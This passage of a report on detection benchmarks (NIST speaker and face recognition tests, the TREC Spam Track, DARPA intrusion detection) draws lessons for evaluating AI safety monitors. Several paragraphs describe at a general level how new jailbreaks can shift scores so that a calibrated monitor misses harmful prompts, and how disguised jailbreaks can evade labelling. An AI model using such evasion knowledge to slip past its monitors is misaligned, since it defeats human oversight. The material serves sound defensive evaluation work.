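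### Doddington's case for the low false alarm region

An average over all users may be a poor guide to results for the users who matter most to the host. Doddington examined the calibration of a few systems that had done well in the 2010 evaluation. He proposed a modified cost function that better represents calibration where false alarms must be very rare, as in intelligence work.

The 2012 plan explains why C_llr is poorly suited to this purpose. Most non-target trials get low scores, and the system correctly rejects them. Exactly how low those scores are doesn't matter in the low false alarm region, but it has a large influence on C_llr. A short calculation shows that all priors below 1% together contribute only 0.7% of C_llr for the no-information system, and about 3% for the invented system with correct scores. Calibration could therefore be poor at every operating point that NIST used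 in 2012 with little effect on C_llr.

NIST's plan therefore described a variant called C_llr-M10. It leaves out trials that score below the threshold at which the system would miss 10% of targets. NIST considered this a reasonable limit given the technology of the time.

The choice of threshold range also affects how teams build their systems. Teams usually calibrate by multiplying each raw score by one constant and adding another, choosing both constants on labelled data. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013), by Brümmer and Doddington, tested this on a system from the 2012 evaluation. They fitted the constants to about 120 million scores from earlier rounds and tested them on about 80 million trials from 2012. Logistic regression, the standard fitting method, gave good calibration at low thresholds but did worse at the high ones that NIST used.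 Methods that gave more weight to high thresholds did better there, but at least one of them was less accurate at low thresholds, so a team could not calibrate well across both ranges with only two constants.

The conflict between Brümmer's broad test and Doddington's narrow one comes partly from the straight-line correction. In *A comparison of linear and non-linear calibrations for speaker recognition*, Brümmer, Swart and van Leeuwen (2014) found that curved corrections stayed accurate over a wider range. The most flexible one still failed at the lowest priors, probably because the training data contained too few false alarms there. Data are scarcest in the region Doddington cared about, so a host with rare targets has good reason to test that region directly. NIST did roughly this by keeping detection cost at a few low false alarm operating points as its main measure, with C_llr as an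 alternative.

### How well real systems were calibrated

NIST has published the gap between actual and minimum cost mostly in charts. *SRE12 Results* marks both costs on the DET curves, and Sadjadi and colleagues show them for 2021 as pairs of bars. These charts show which systems had a large gap, but its exact size is hard to read from them.

In a research test rather than an official round, Van Leeuwen and Brümmer calibrated a system on 427,375 telephone trials from 2008 and applied the result to about 10 million from 2010, with recordings cut to various lengths. Over 25 combinations of length, C_llr averaged 0.376 with logistic regression, against a minimum of 0.370, so calibration error accounted for less than 2% of the score. The result is encouraging, but conditions were favourable because both sets came from NIST telephone collections only two years apart.

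The official 2010 round went less smoothly. According to Brümmer and de Villiers, participants were at first "at a loss" over how to calibrate for the new operating point. Their plots show two systems from Brno University of Technology, both calibrated on the 2008 evaluation data and tested on the same 2010 condition. Only one was well calibrated, so the choice of data alone did not guarantee good calibration.

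In 2021 NIST made the task harder by mixing telephone calls with sound from videos. Some trials paired a call with a video, and some paired recordings in different languages. Most of the best audio systems were still well calibrated. In the audio-visual track, systems could also use the person's face. Combining voice and face greatly improved accuracy, but calibration errors stayed high, and Sadjadi and colleagues traced them mainly to the face recognition part.

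The size of the gap also depends on how the host computes the minimum cost. Suppose a system's scores run too high for telephone calls and too low for videos. If the host finds the best threshold for each source separately, the minimum cost is low and the mismatch counts as calibration loss. Using one threshold for both raises the minimum cost, so the mismatch looks like poor detection. *The NIST CTS Speaker Recognition Challenge* (2022), on NIST's leaderboard for telephone speech, describes using a separate threshold for each of its two data sources. The 2021 evaluation used one threshold for all conditions, so its gaps are not directly comparable with those in the challenge.

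### When the conditions change

Scores stay calibrated when the share of targets changes. If the share doubles from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, the operator lowers the threshold by about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, and the likelihood ratios stay correct. But changes in the trials themselves, such as background noise, a new language or a different microphone, can shift the scores of targets and non-targets, and then log β is no longer the right threshold.

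The standard calibration method depends on having data that closely match the evaluation conditions. Ferrer, Nandwana and colleagues describe it in *Toward Fail-Safe Speaker Recognition* as fitting a linear function to data selected for that match. NIST often helped teams find such data. In 2021 it released a development set of 20 people from the same collection as the test speakers, with recordings that mirrored the test conditions. That year's audio systems were well calibrated, but this is evidence only of how teams perform when they have a sample of the test conditions in advance.

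The 2016 plan was more demanding. NIST offered development recordings in Cebuano and Mandarin but tested systems on speakers of Tagalog and Cantonese. Teams had about 2,200 unlabelled calls from the wider collection, but the labelled examples closest to the test were in the development languages. They had to calibrate on those languages and were then scored on the test languages at thresholds NIST had fixed.

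The 2016 design is the closer model for monitors. A developer can label plenty of known jailbreaks and calibrate a monitor on them, but an attacker will look for prompts that the monitor scores too low. If a new jailbreak lowers the scores of harmful prompts from 8 to 3, a monitor with a threshold of 4.6 misses them all, however well its developer calibrated it on the old jailbreaks. The operator cannot correct for this by adjusting β, because the likelihood ratios are wrong. The operator would need labelled examples of the new attack to discover the error.

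## Face recognition: sequestered images and submitted software

In the speaker evaluations, teams received the test recordings and promised not to listen to them. NIST's face recognition tests avoid the need for such a promise by having developers submit software, which NIST runs on sequestered data, meaning test data that the host never releases to participants. The images come from US government systems for visas, immigration, border crossings and arrests, and few of the people in them could have agreed to publication. Publishing the private conversations that would best test a monitor would raise the same problem of consent.

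In July 2023, NIST split its Face Recognition Vendor Test into two evaluations. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers software that establishes identity by deciding whether two photos show the same person (verification) or searching a database for a face (identification). The Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) covers software that analyses face images for other purposes. The FATE tracks listed on NIST's *FRTE/FATE/IREX Submission Form* include age estimation, image quality and the detection of morphs, which are blends of two people's faces.

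### From agreement to published result

According to NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), a developer takes part by signing a participation agreement, wrapping its software in NIST's published C++ interface, running it through a validation package, encrypting the result and sending NIST a download link. Participation is free and open to developers worldwide.

*Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023) specifies a verification interface with three main functions. The first loads the software's settings. The second turns one or more photos of a person into a template, a block of data in a format the developer chooses. The third compares two templates and returns a similarity score. Because the developer sends a compiled library, NIST can run the software without needing the source code or giving the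 developer the photos.

Time limits apply to the median operation on a single processor core. Making a template from a small photo may take up to 1.5 seconds, and comparing two templates up to 0.1 milliseconds. Before March 2021, the limit for a comparison was 5 milliseconds. The 195 billion comparisons in one experiment described below would take a single core about 31 years at the old limit and less than eight months at the newer one.

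NIST validates the software, times it, runs the full evaluation, generates a report and publishes it, completing each step before starting the next. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, explain that validation only confirms that the software gives the same outputs at NIST as on the developer's machines. The validation images need not resemble the test images. If the software is too slow or crashes, NIST stops and asks for a new version. If it tries to reach a server or any other outside resource, NIST halts all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports. NIST also supplies no training images and forbids the software to adapt to the test data, because customers nearly always use such products as shipped.

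The software sometimes fails to process a photo. It must still return a template, and NIST gives any comparison that involves the failed photo a similarity of zero, which adds misses and removes false alarms. A developer cannot limit rejections to the difficult photos that would otherwise cause false alarms, because the software cannot determine whether a given photo will be used in a same-person comparison, a different-person comparison or both. A test of monitors would need a similar rule for a monitor that times out or returns an error.

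A developer may submit once every four calendar months. Grother and colleagues say the limit is meant to control computing costs and to slow developers' tuning of their software to the test data. Every result gives a developer some information about the hidden images, even though nobody outside NIST sees them.

NIST publishes the results under the developer's name. The participation agreement for the identification track, *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), prohibits anonymous entries and lets a developer withdraw without a record of its entry only until NIST receives the software. Buyers can look up a company's results, which they cannot do in the speaker evaluations because the curves there are unnamed. The agreement does not require the software to be on sale or in use, so the tested version may not be the one the company sells.

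### Testing without rounds

NIST used to test face recognition every two to four years. According to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), companies began asking for more frequent tests as the technology improved, and NIST changed the schedule in 2017. The verification track now has no closing date. NIST tests submissions in the order they arrive and reissues the report whenever it finishes testing a new algorithm. *CHEXIA-FACE Concept, Evaluation Plan and API* (Grother and Ngan, 2016) follows the older pattern. It plans a 2016 face test with three submission deadlines, interim results after the first two, and one final public report.

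Continuous testing suits a fast-moving market because a developer with a better product does not have to wait years for an independent result. Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT* counted 814 verification algorithms from 296 developers since 2017. The drawback is that a developer can submit software for testing on the same hidden images three times a year, whereas each round of the speaker evaluations used new recordings.

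Because NIST holds the software, it can also study a new question by running existing submissions on different images, without organising a new round. In speaker recognition, only the teams could rerun their old systems. NIST normally runs only a developer's two most recent face algorithms on new datasets, though, and Grother and colleagues acknowledge that an older one could be better than both.

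### A threshold that NIST finds for itself

In verification, the miss rate on same-person pairs is called the false non-match rate, and the false alarm rate on different-person pairs is called the false match rate. NIST fixes a very low false match rate, finds the threshold that produces it for each algorithm, and ranks algorithms by their false non-match rate at that threshold. Biometric Update reports in *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* that Iris ID's algorithm had a false non-match rate of 1.08% on border photos at a false match rate of one in a million, which ranked it 112th among more than 350 algorithms.

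To find the threshold, NIST sorts the scores of the different-person pairs and picks the lowest value that keeps the false match rate at or below the target. In one set of 93 million mugshot pairs, a target of 0.003% leaves about 2,800 pairs at or above the threshold, and a target of one in a million leaves about 93. Both counts exceed Doddington's minimum of 30 errors, but the same photo appears in many pairs, so the errors are not independent.

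NIST sets each threshold itself in its face recognition evaluations and does not ask developers for calibrated scores. The ranking therefore reflects only how well the software separates same-person from different-person pairs, much as the minimum detection cost does in speaker recognition.

A buyer still needs a threshold, and Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) note in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that in practice it usually comes from the vendor. The ranking doesn't show whether the vendor's recommended threshold delivers the promised false match rate. NIST's own threshold is a useful starting point if the buyer has the same version of the software, but the buyer's cameras and customers may produce different scores. Grother and colleagues advise owners to use their own images to measure the algorithm they have deployed.

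This is less of a burden for face recognition than it would be for many detectors, because photos of any two different customers make a different-person pair. An owner can collect millions of these pairs and use them to set the false match rate directly. The operator of a monitor also has plenty of harmless traffic, but a few harmful prompts are mixed in with it. At a very low false alarm rate, those harmful prompts could make up much of what the monitor flags, so someone would have to read the flagged prompts before setting the threshold.

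### One threshold, different groups

In 2019 NIST tested how a threshold set on one population performs on others. The study covered 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people and 189 algorithms from 99 developers. For the main experiment on false matches, Grother and colleagues set the threshold of each of 126 verification algorithms to give a false match rate of 0.003% on mugshots. They then used the same thresholds to compare about 442,000 photos from applications for immigration benefits with about as many photos of other people. The applicants came from 24 countries, chosen for their low levels of long-distance immigration so that country of birth could serve as a rough proxy for race.

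When one of the more accurate algorithms compared two people of the same sex and country of birth, its false match rate was 0.0046% for Poland and 0.24% for Vietnam. Across the study, false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100 or more, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. False match rates were generally highest for West African, East African and East Asian faces and lowest for Eastern European ones. They were also two to five times higher for women than for men, and higher for children and the elderly than for middle-aged adults.

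Part of the excess over the 0.003% target comes from how NIST paired the photos. It set the threshold on randomly paired mugshots, which are often easy to tell apart. For each country, pairing photos of people of the same age, sex and country instead of pairing at random raised the false match rate more than tenfold. But closer pairing does not explain the gap between Poland and Vietnam, because the same pairing rule applied to both.

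An evaluator can easily miss such a gap. Many academic studies compare groups' false non-match rates at the same false match rate, which gives each group its own threshold. Grother and colleagues object that real systems nearly always use a single threshold for everyone. Setting a separate threshold for each group removes the difference in false match rates that a single threshold produces. They recommend reporting both error rates for each group at the common threshold. For a monitor, the groups might be languages, dialects or professions, and a low overall false alarm rate could hide a high one for nurses.

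The study did not establish a cause. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matter. Some identification algorithms showed no detectable difference in false matches between groups, so large gaps are not inevitable. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group with an interest in sales, replied that in the mugshot tests only four of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1% for any group. That is true of absolute rates, but 1% is a lax standard for security software, more than 300 times the rate NIST used to set thresholds in its cross-country experiment.

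Since 2017, NIST had been giving developers of verification software separate results for each group. Grother and colleagues concede that developers still had a stronger incentive to lower their overall false non-match rate, which determined the rankings. They planned to report accuracy in a way that would encourage developers to equalise false match rates across groups. If the organisers of a campaign for monitors want even performance across groups, they should probably build that into the main score.

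### Detecting photos and masks

A person can also hold up a photo of somebody else to the camera or wear a mask. Software that detects these presentation attacks is closer to a monitor than face matching is, because it looks for deliberate deception. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers, who could submit up to two each in January and February 2023. The test set held about 20,000 attacks of nine types and 21,000 genuine images. All 82 algorithms attempted to detect impersonation, where the attacker poses as someone else. Only 27 also attempted to detect evasion, where the attacker tries to avoid recognition.

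NIST reported results at two operating points. The first measures the miss rate when the software flags 1% of genuine images, for uses such as automated border gates, where attacks are rare and delays are disruptive. The second measures the false alarm rate when the software misses 1% of attacks, for uses such as access to a bank account. The table gives the lowest miss rate any algorithm achieved on still images at the first operating point.

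| Attack type | Impersonation task | Evasion task |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, undisclosed | 7% | 13% |
| Type 2, undisclosed | not tested | 12% |
| Type 3, flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Type 4, undisclosed | 13% | 62% |
| Type 5, undisclosed | not tested | 0% |
| Type 6, protective face mask | not tested | 0% |
| Type 7, undisclosed | 1.2% | 14% |
| Type 8, printed photo or screen | 0% | 0.9% |
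| Type 8, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% |
| Type 9, undisclosed | not tested | 5.2% |

No single algorithm achieved all of these results. The best one on Type 1 impersonation, from Kakao Brain, was not among the ten best on Type 4, where the tenth-best algorithm missed 59%. Rankings also depended on the operating point. On Type 1 impersonation, one of iProov's algorithms ranked first when the limit was on misses but fell outside the top ten when the limit was on false alarms. This is a real example of the crossing curves that the invented Systems A and B illustrated earlier.

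Some of the good results are fragile. Images of the ordinary photo attack usually show the edge of the print or tablet and the attacker's hands, and four algorithms missed none of the 1,417 images. When NIST zoomed in to hide the edges and hands, error rates rose for every algorithm, and the tenth-best miss rate went from 0.8% to 6%. The software had probably learned to rely partly on frames and fingers. Other results are based on few images. NIST had only 207 images of silicone masks and 105 of Type 2, so a 1% miss rate on Type 2 would mean missing one image.

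NIST meant to keep all nine attack types secret. Ngan and colleagues wanted to encourage software that copes with unknown attacks and discourage tuning to particular ones, and they point out that real attackers do not advertise their methods. After seeing the results, NIST named the types that several developers could detect well and withheld the rest. Type 5 stayed secret even though one algorithm caught every example, because only one developer could detect it reliably. NIST publishes error rates for the withheld types under numbered labels, so developers can see that a weakness exists without attackers learning what it is, but buyers cannot judge whether Type 4, for example, threatens their business.

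Public sources already described all nine attack types, so a diligent developer could have prepared for them despite the secrecy. The test also used archived images, so no attacker could study a submitted algorithm and look for a way past it. It did not cover injection attacks, which bypass the camera and feed a fake image directly into the system. The miss rates therefore apply to known attacks by people who do not adapt.

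### What the arrangement costs

NIST describes its datasets and points to public samples of some kinds of photo, but a developer who suspects that the sequestered images are wrongly labelled or untypical cannot inspect them. Labels are fairly objective in face recognition, because two photos either show the same person or do not. Labels for monitors depend on a policy, so sequestering the test data would also hide disagreements about the labels.

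The tests also depend on a single host. Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* reported that NIST suspended its face and iris tests in August 2025. During the US government shutdown that autumn, the NIST programme page carried a notice that submitted forms would get no response. Developers cannot run the official test elsewhere during such a gap, because only NIST has the images.

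Finally, test data go out of date. When people began wearing masks during the coronavirus pandemic, NIST's existing photos no longer represented many of the faces that cameras captured. NIST published a separate evaluation of masked faces in July 2020, using algorithms from before the pandemic, and another in January 2022, using newer ones. It could publish the first within months because it already had the older software. Masks were also easy to notice, whereas a new kind of jailbreak may circulate for some time before the host of a hidden test set learns about it.

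## Spam filtering at TREC: private mail and an adversary who writes text

A spam filter does much the same job as a monitor. It reads a stream of text from strangers, some of whom are trying to get past it, and a false alarm can make its user miss an important message. NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly set of evaluations of text search and sorting, included a Spam Track from 2005 to 2007. Gordon Cormack of the University of Waterloo coordinated it. *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2006) reports that the first round tested 53 filters from 17 organisations on 318,482 messages. The track provided a workable way to test filters on private text, but it could not test how they cope with spammers who respond to them.

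### Scoring with feedback

All filters ran inside the same free toolkit, which passes them messages in order of arrival. For each message, the filter returns a decision, spam or ham (legitimate mail), and a score that rises with the likelihood of spam. The toolkit then gives the filter the correct label, which it can learn from before the next message. In *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*, Cormack and Lynam explain that they supplied no separate training set because they wanted to model real use, but error rates still settled quickly.

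Many researchers instead used tenfold cross-validation, which divides a collection into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. Cormack (2008), in *Email Spam Filtering*, points out that this method assumes spam does not change over time. A filter may train on next month's spam before it classifies this month's. The track prevented this by presenting messages in chronological order.

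Immediate feedback makes the test easier than real use, since no real user corrects every mistake at once. In 2006 the track added a test with delayed labels, which arrived in batches after an average of 500 to 1,000 messages. The main measure was the area above the ROC curve, which is 1 minus the AUC, so lower is better. In the combined results in Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview*, a filter by Fidelis Assis came first with immediate feedback, with an area of 0.030%. With delayed labels, its area rose to 0.191%. A filter from Tufts University rose only from 0.037% to 0.108%, so it came first in the delayed test.

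*TREC 2007 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack, 2007) describes a test with partial feedback, in which filters learned the labels of some users' mail but had to classify everyone's. In a new version of the delayed test, labels stopped for good after the first 10,000 messages of the public collection or the first 20,000 of the private one. *The Sixteenth Text Retrieval Conference* (NIST, 2008) reports that, on public mail, the loss of labels raised the area above the ROC curve for one of Waterloo's filters from 0.0055% to 0.0086%. On private mail, the area rose about tenfold, from 0.0076% to 0.0787%. The private mail covered seven months and the public mail three, so changes in the mail may explain part of the difference. However, Cormack saw no substantial further decline in performance as the time since the last label grew.

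In a third 2007 test, a filter could choose 1,000 messages to have labelled. The best methods selected messages that scored close to the threshold. One Tufts filter achieved an area of 0.0144% this way, compared with 0.0103% when it received all 75,419 labels.

The operator of a monitor is in a similar position, because reviewers can label only a small part of the traffic. Having them label borderline cases makes good use of their time, but it would not uncover a new jailbreak that the monitor scores as clearly harmless.

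### Sending the filter to the mail

People can easily save their own mail, but they can hardly ever get permission from all their correspondents to publish it. The track therefore used both public and private collections. For the private ones, Cormack and Lynam (2007), in *TREC 2007 Spam (and Email) Track Guidelines*, set out a procedure that takes the detector to the data:

1. Each team submits a working filter and licenses TREC to run it.
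2. The person who holds the mail labels it and runs every filter on it, without network access.
3. The holder returns a file with four items per message: an identifier, the filter's decision, the correct label and the score.

The teams never see the mail, and the host does not need to see it either, whereas in NIST's face recognition tests the host must have its own copy of the sequestered images. Developers learn little about their mistakes when they cannot see the mail, but whoever holds it can help by describing the misclassified messages. For one of the 2005 collections, Cormack and Lynam could report whether each one was, for example, a newsletter, a personal letter or a phishing attempt.

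The 2005 round had three private collections, each from one person, known as Mr. X, S. B. and T. M. The public collection combined about 39,000 legitimate messages, mostly from the energy company Enron, with about 53,000 spam messages. US regulators had released the Enron mail during an investigation. Most of the spam dated from 2005, so the organisers changed names, addresses and dates to make it look as if Enron's server had received it in 2001 and 2002. They then searched for signs of the changes that a filter could use to identify spam, and removed a handful, such as wrong daylight saving times. Tests that mix invented attacks with real harmless prompts carry the same risk, because a monitor may detect signs of how the attacks were made instead of the attacks themselves.

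Teams ran their own filters on the public mail only after submitting them. In 2007 the submission deadline was 12 July, and the organisers released the public mail the next day.

Cormack and Lynam's preliminary analysis found that results on the artificial public collection differed from the private results no more than the private results differed from one another. They had expected the public collection to give odd results. The table shows the miss rate of five filters at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

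| Filter | Public | Mr. X | S. B. | T. M. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jožef Stefan Institute | 1.8% | 9.7% | 12.1% | 10.3% |
| CRM114 | 4.5% | 9.7% | 27.5% | 5.6% |
| Bogofilter | 3.4% | 3.9% | 31.0% | 19.9% |
| dbacl | 5.2% | 10.2% | 28.5% | 20.5% |
| York University | 34.2% | 6.1% | 30.5% | 39.2% |

The first row is less reassuring than the organisers' conclusion. The best filter overall, from the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, missed more than five times as much spam on each private collection as on the public one. York's filter did far better on Mr. X's mail than on the public mail. Some of these figures are uncertain, because 0.1% of the good mail is only nine messages for Mr. X and six for S. B., well short of Doddington's 30 errors. For T. M. it is about 150 messages, so the gap there is unlikely to be due to chance. In 2006 the public English collection looked more typical. Assis's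 filter had an area of 0.054% on it, between the 0.036% and 0.130% it had on the two private collections.

The track was not fully independent of its participants. Cormack and Lynam credit the T. M. collection to Tony Meyer, who also entered filters, though his best one ranked only ninth on it. In 2007 Waterloo staff ran the private test, and Waterloo also entered filters. Its filters took the top four places on the public collection with immediate feedback, while Tufts took the top two on the private one. A campaign for monitors would also need organizations that hold many private conversations, and the obvious ones are companies that build monitors.

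### Why the track set no cost ratio

The organisers reported the false alarm rate and the miss rate separately, and declined to say how many missed spam messages are as bad as one lost good message. Cormack and Lynam compare the two rates to a car's deaths per 100 million kilometres and its fuel consumption. A buyer wants both to be low, but their sum is meaningless. The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the message contained and whether the user notices the loss. Cormack's 2008 review gives the example of a traveller who will notice that an electronic ticket hasn't arrived and look for it, whereas a spouse's urgent request to come home may go unseen.

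To score a filter's decisions with a single number, the track used the logistic average of its false alarm and miss rates. This is the error rate whose logit is halfway between the logits of the two rates, where the logit of a rate x is the logarithm of its odds, log(x / (1 − x)). When both rates are small, the logistic average is close to the square root of their product, so halving one makes up for doubling the other.

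On the public collection, IBM's filter flagged 2.38% of good mail and missed 0.20% of spam, while dbacl flagged 0.51% and missed 0.93%, yet both have a logistic average of 0.69%. Under NIST's normalised detection cost with β = 1, dbacl is clearly better (0.014 against 0.026), and a higher β widens the gap. Most people in the field thought false alarms were worse than misses, so few would have called the two filters equal.

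IBM's filter also shows how misleading the area above the ROC curve can be. A bug made the filter fail on every message larger than 100 kilobytes. In the combined 2005 results, it ranked 22nd by area but fourth by miss rate at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

Without an official β, the teams also had to guess where to put their thresholds. Bogofilter flagged 0.01% of good mail and missed 10.5% of spam, while one CRM114 filter flagged 2.6% and missed 0.15%. Ranking the filters by one error rate nearly reversed their ranking by the other. An outsider cannot tell whether a team set its threshold badly or had different priorities. The organisers could have published costs at more than one value of β, as NIST later did in speaker recognition. That would have avoided the problem without favouring one ratio.

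### Correcting the labels

A filter's measured accuracy depends on the accuracy of the labels. Mr. X had reported his filter's mistakes while reading his mail, and the organisers took the resulting labels as a first draft. They ran several filters on the mail, had a person re-examine each message where a filter disagreed with the label, corrected any wrong labels, and repeated the process with other filters. After five rounds they had found 421 spam messages that the first draft had labelled as good mail. With the original labels, a perfect filter would have appeared to flag about 4.5% of the good mail by mistake, compared with the 0.08% measured for Bogofilter on the corrected labels.

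This method saves much reading, but it finds only errors that at least one filter exposes. If the first labeller and every filter misclassify a spam message, it stays in the collection as good mail, and every filter gets credit for passing it. The same could happen with a well-disguised jailbreak.

Some messages were hard for anyone to judge. TREC defined spam as unsolicited, unwanted and indiscriminate mail from a sender with no current relationship to the recipient. The Enron collection had a lot of sports betting pools, stock tips and religious mailings. The organisers first labelled many of these spam, then changed their minds after searching the collection for signs that recipients had subscribed.

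*SpamOrHam* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes a website where the public voted on messages from the 2005 public collection. According to Cormack's review, the site gathered 357,380 votes, about 6.75% of which disagreed with the official labels. The Jožef Stefan Institute's filter disagreed with those labels on only 0.23% of good mail and 0.95% of spam, so the public's votes would have been far too noisy to measure it. Even with careful labelling, one researcher who judged the same 1,900 messages twice contradicted himself on three of them, or 0.16%. A false alarm rate of 0.01% on the public collection is about four messages, so a few wrong labels could double it.

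### Yesterday's spammers

Spammers wrote the test messages to get past the filters of their day, and the track replayed those messages to new filters. Nobody could watch how a submitted filter responded and rewrite the spam to evade it. A filter with a new method was therefore tested on spam written without knowledge of that method, and its results may have been better than it could sustain once many people used it and spammers adapted to it.

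Cormack's review lists the filter's effect on senders among the factors that tests may have to assume away. He argues that every experiment has limiting assumptions, and that anyone who rejected them all would be left with testimonials and uncontrolled observations. He recommends identifying each assumption and measuring its effect in further experiments. Field tests are more realistic but cost more, and their results are harder to compare.

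The track offered some evidence on this point because it collected new mail each year. After the 2006 round, Cormack concluded that the new mail was no harder than the old and that "spammers have not defeated filters". But the filters in the main test received a correct label after every message, and the teams had improved their methods. The result suggests that filters can keep up with spammers if they get prompt and accurate labels, but it does not show how long an unchanged filter would remain effective.

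His defence works well for comparing techniques. In each year of the track, a new approach beat the previous best, beginning in 2005 with filters based on data compression. Replay probably predicts performance in use less reliably for monitors than for spam filters. A spammer has to reach many people with a payload, such as a link or a product name, which gives the filter something to look for. Someone attacking a language model may need only one success, and can see at once whether the model has answered.

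One possible improvement was to test on live mail. Virus Bulletin's *MIT Spam Conference 2007* (2007) previewed a challenge at that year's Conference on Email and Anti-Spam (CEAS), in which filters would process live mail for 24 hours with simulated user feedback. Live mail contains current spam, but spammers were unlikely to adapt within a day to filters that few people used. Testing filters against spammers who adapt to them would require attackers with access to the submitted filters.

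TREC dropped the Spam Track after 2007, and CEAS planned to host a similar laboratory test alongside its live challenge in 2008. The track's organisers had meant to keep the 2005 private mail in escrow so that later filters could be tested on it. Researchers received the public collections under a usage agreement. *TREC 2007 Public Corpus* (Cormack and Lynam, 2007) gives the agreement for the last collection. Developers can now tune their filters on the public messages, and the spam in them is about two decades old.

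## Network intrusion detection: a flawed benchmark that stayed in use

Software that watches a computer network for break-ins also has to find rare attacks in private traffic. In 1998 and 1999, MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran two DARPA-funded evaluations of such software. The organisers came from speech recognition and borrowed much of the format from it, although these were not NIST campaigns. To avoid exposing private data, they generated artificial traffic that they could give to anyone. Critics soon found serious faults in that traffic, but researchers kept using it for years.

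### A simulated air base

In *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, Lippmann, Fried and colleagues explain why they ruled out real traffic. Recording a working network while attacking it would have exposed private messages and could have damaged the network. Removing private details from an ordinary recording would have meant checking every email, file transfer and web session, and attacks added afterwards might have left telltale traces.

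They therefore built a closed network to imitate the traffic between a small Air Force base and the internet. A few real machines simulated thousands, and programs simulated secretaries, programmers and managers sending mail, browsing the web and logging in to other computers. Some of the emails were real messages from public mailing lists. Others were generated to match the frequencies of words and word pairs in about 10,000 real emails.

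The organisers launched more than 300 attacks of four kinds on this network. Probes scan a network for weaknesses, and denial-of-service attacks crash or overload a machine. In a remote-to-local attack an outsider gains access to a machine, and in a user-to-root attack an ordinary user gains an administrator's powers.

Six research groups took part in 1998. They received seven weeks of traffic with the attacks labelled, to tune their systems, and then two weeks of unlabelled test traffic. For each connection they returned a score, with higher scores meaning that an attack was more likely. The test traffic included attack types absent from the training traffic, four of which the organisers had invented for the test.

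Lincoln Laboratory plotted the results as ROC curves, which it considered new to the field. One axis showed false alarms per day instead of the usual false alarm rate, because Lippmann and colleagues wanted the plots to reflect the workload of the analysts who check alarms. They judged a system with hundreds of false alarms a day almost unusable.

### Known and unseen attacks

At ten false alarms a day, the two best systems in each attack category detected on average between 63% and 93% of the attacks whose types had appeared in training. For new types of denial-of-service and remote-to-local attack, the average was below 25%. In the other two categories, the systems detected new attacks about as well as old ones because both left similar traces. The test had only 120 attacks, so small differences between systems may be due to chance.

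The three best systems all missed the four invented attacks. One of these attacks hid an outsider's commands in what looked like ordinary web browsing. The systems also missed a new attack that should have been easy to spot, in which one user received about 10,000 identical emails within seconds.

*The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes a second round that concentrated on new attacks. Eight groups took part. The organisers also redesigned some old attacks to escape the kinds of system they had tested in 1998. This made them a limited kind of adaptive attacker, which the spam track never had. At ten false alarms a day, the best system in each category detected on average 72% of old attacks in their plain form and 19% of new ones. Every system completely missed the same ten of the 58 attack types. Some systems did not monitor the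 part of the traffic that carried the attack, and others had rules that flagged only rapid scans, not slow ones.

McHugh's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) is the fullest critique of the evaluations. He accepts that the systems were very poor at detecting new attacks, a result that hardly depends on the background traffic or the scoring. He adds that the organisers could probably have obtained that result with much less effort.

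### False alarms out of how many?

The false alarm results are much harder to interpret. Axelsson had calculated how rare false alarms need to be at a hypothetical site with a few dozen computers and a million log entries a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each producing about ten log entries, so he grouped the million entries into 100,000 events, two of them intrusions.

| False alarm rate per event | Intrusions detected | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
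|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 1 | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 70% | 1 | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 2% |

Axelsson expected operators to ignore a system long before 98% of its alarms were false. Based on studies of power station and factory staff, he thought most operators would stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false.

DARPA's goal for the systems it funded was a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a hundred times higher than the rate in the table's first two rows. McHugh points out that DARPA never specified what the 0.1% was a percentage of. Some systems judge each packet (the small unit in which networks carry data) separately, while others make one decision about a whole connection, which contains many packets. The 1998 test traffic contained about 66,000 normal connections a day, so 0.1% of connections would be about 66 false alarms a day. If each connection had 20 packets,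 0.1% of packets would be about 1,320.

McHugh argues that the right unit is whatever body of data a system uses for one decision. This makes each system's rate meaningful, but rates based on different units cannot be compared directly. In the 1999 round, the organisers simplified scoring by no longer giving teams a list of connections to label. They asked only for the time and target of each suspected attack, with a score, which left no count of decisions from which to calculate a rate.

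Counting false alarms per day avoids choosing a unit, but the result depends on the amount of traffic. McHugh traced the measure to work in the 1970s on finding keywords in speech, where a military customer thought operators could handle only a limited number of alarms. He notes that anyone could change the daily count by altering the timestamps in the data. The simulated base's network carried a few tens of kilobits per second, while a university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500. He estimated that the systems might raise 10 to 100 times as many false alarms per day on a faster network.

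In the headline result from 1998, the best system detected about 75% of the test attacks, or nine a day, with fewer than two false alarms a day. If false alarms rose a hundredfold and the number of attacks stayed the same, there could be about 20 false alarms for every attack detected.

### Traffic that nobody had validated

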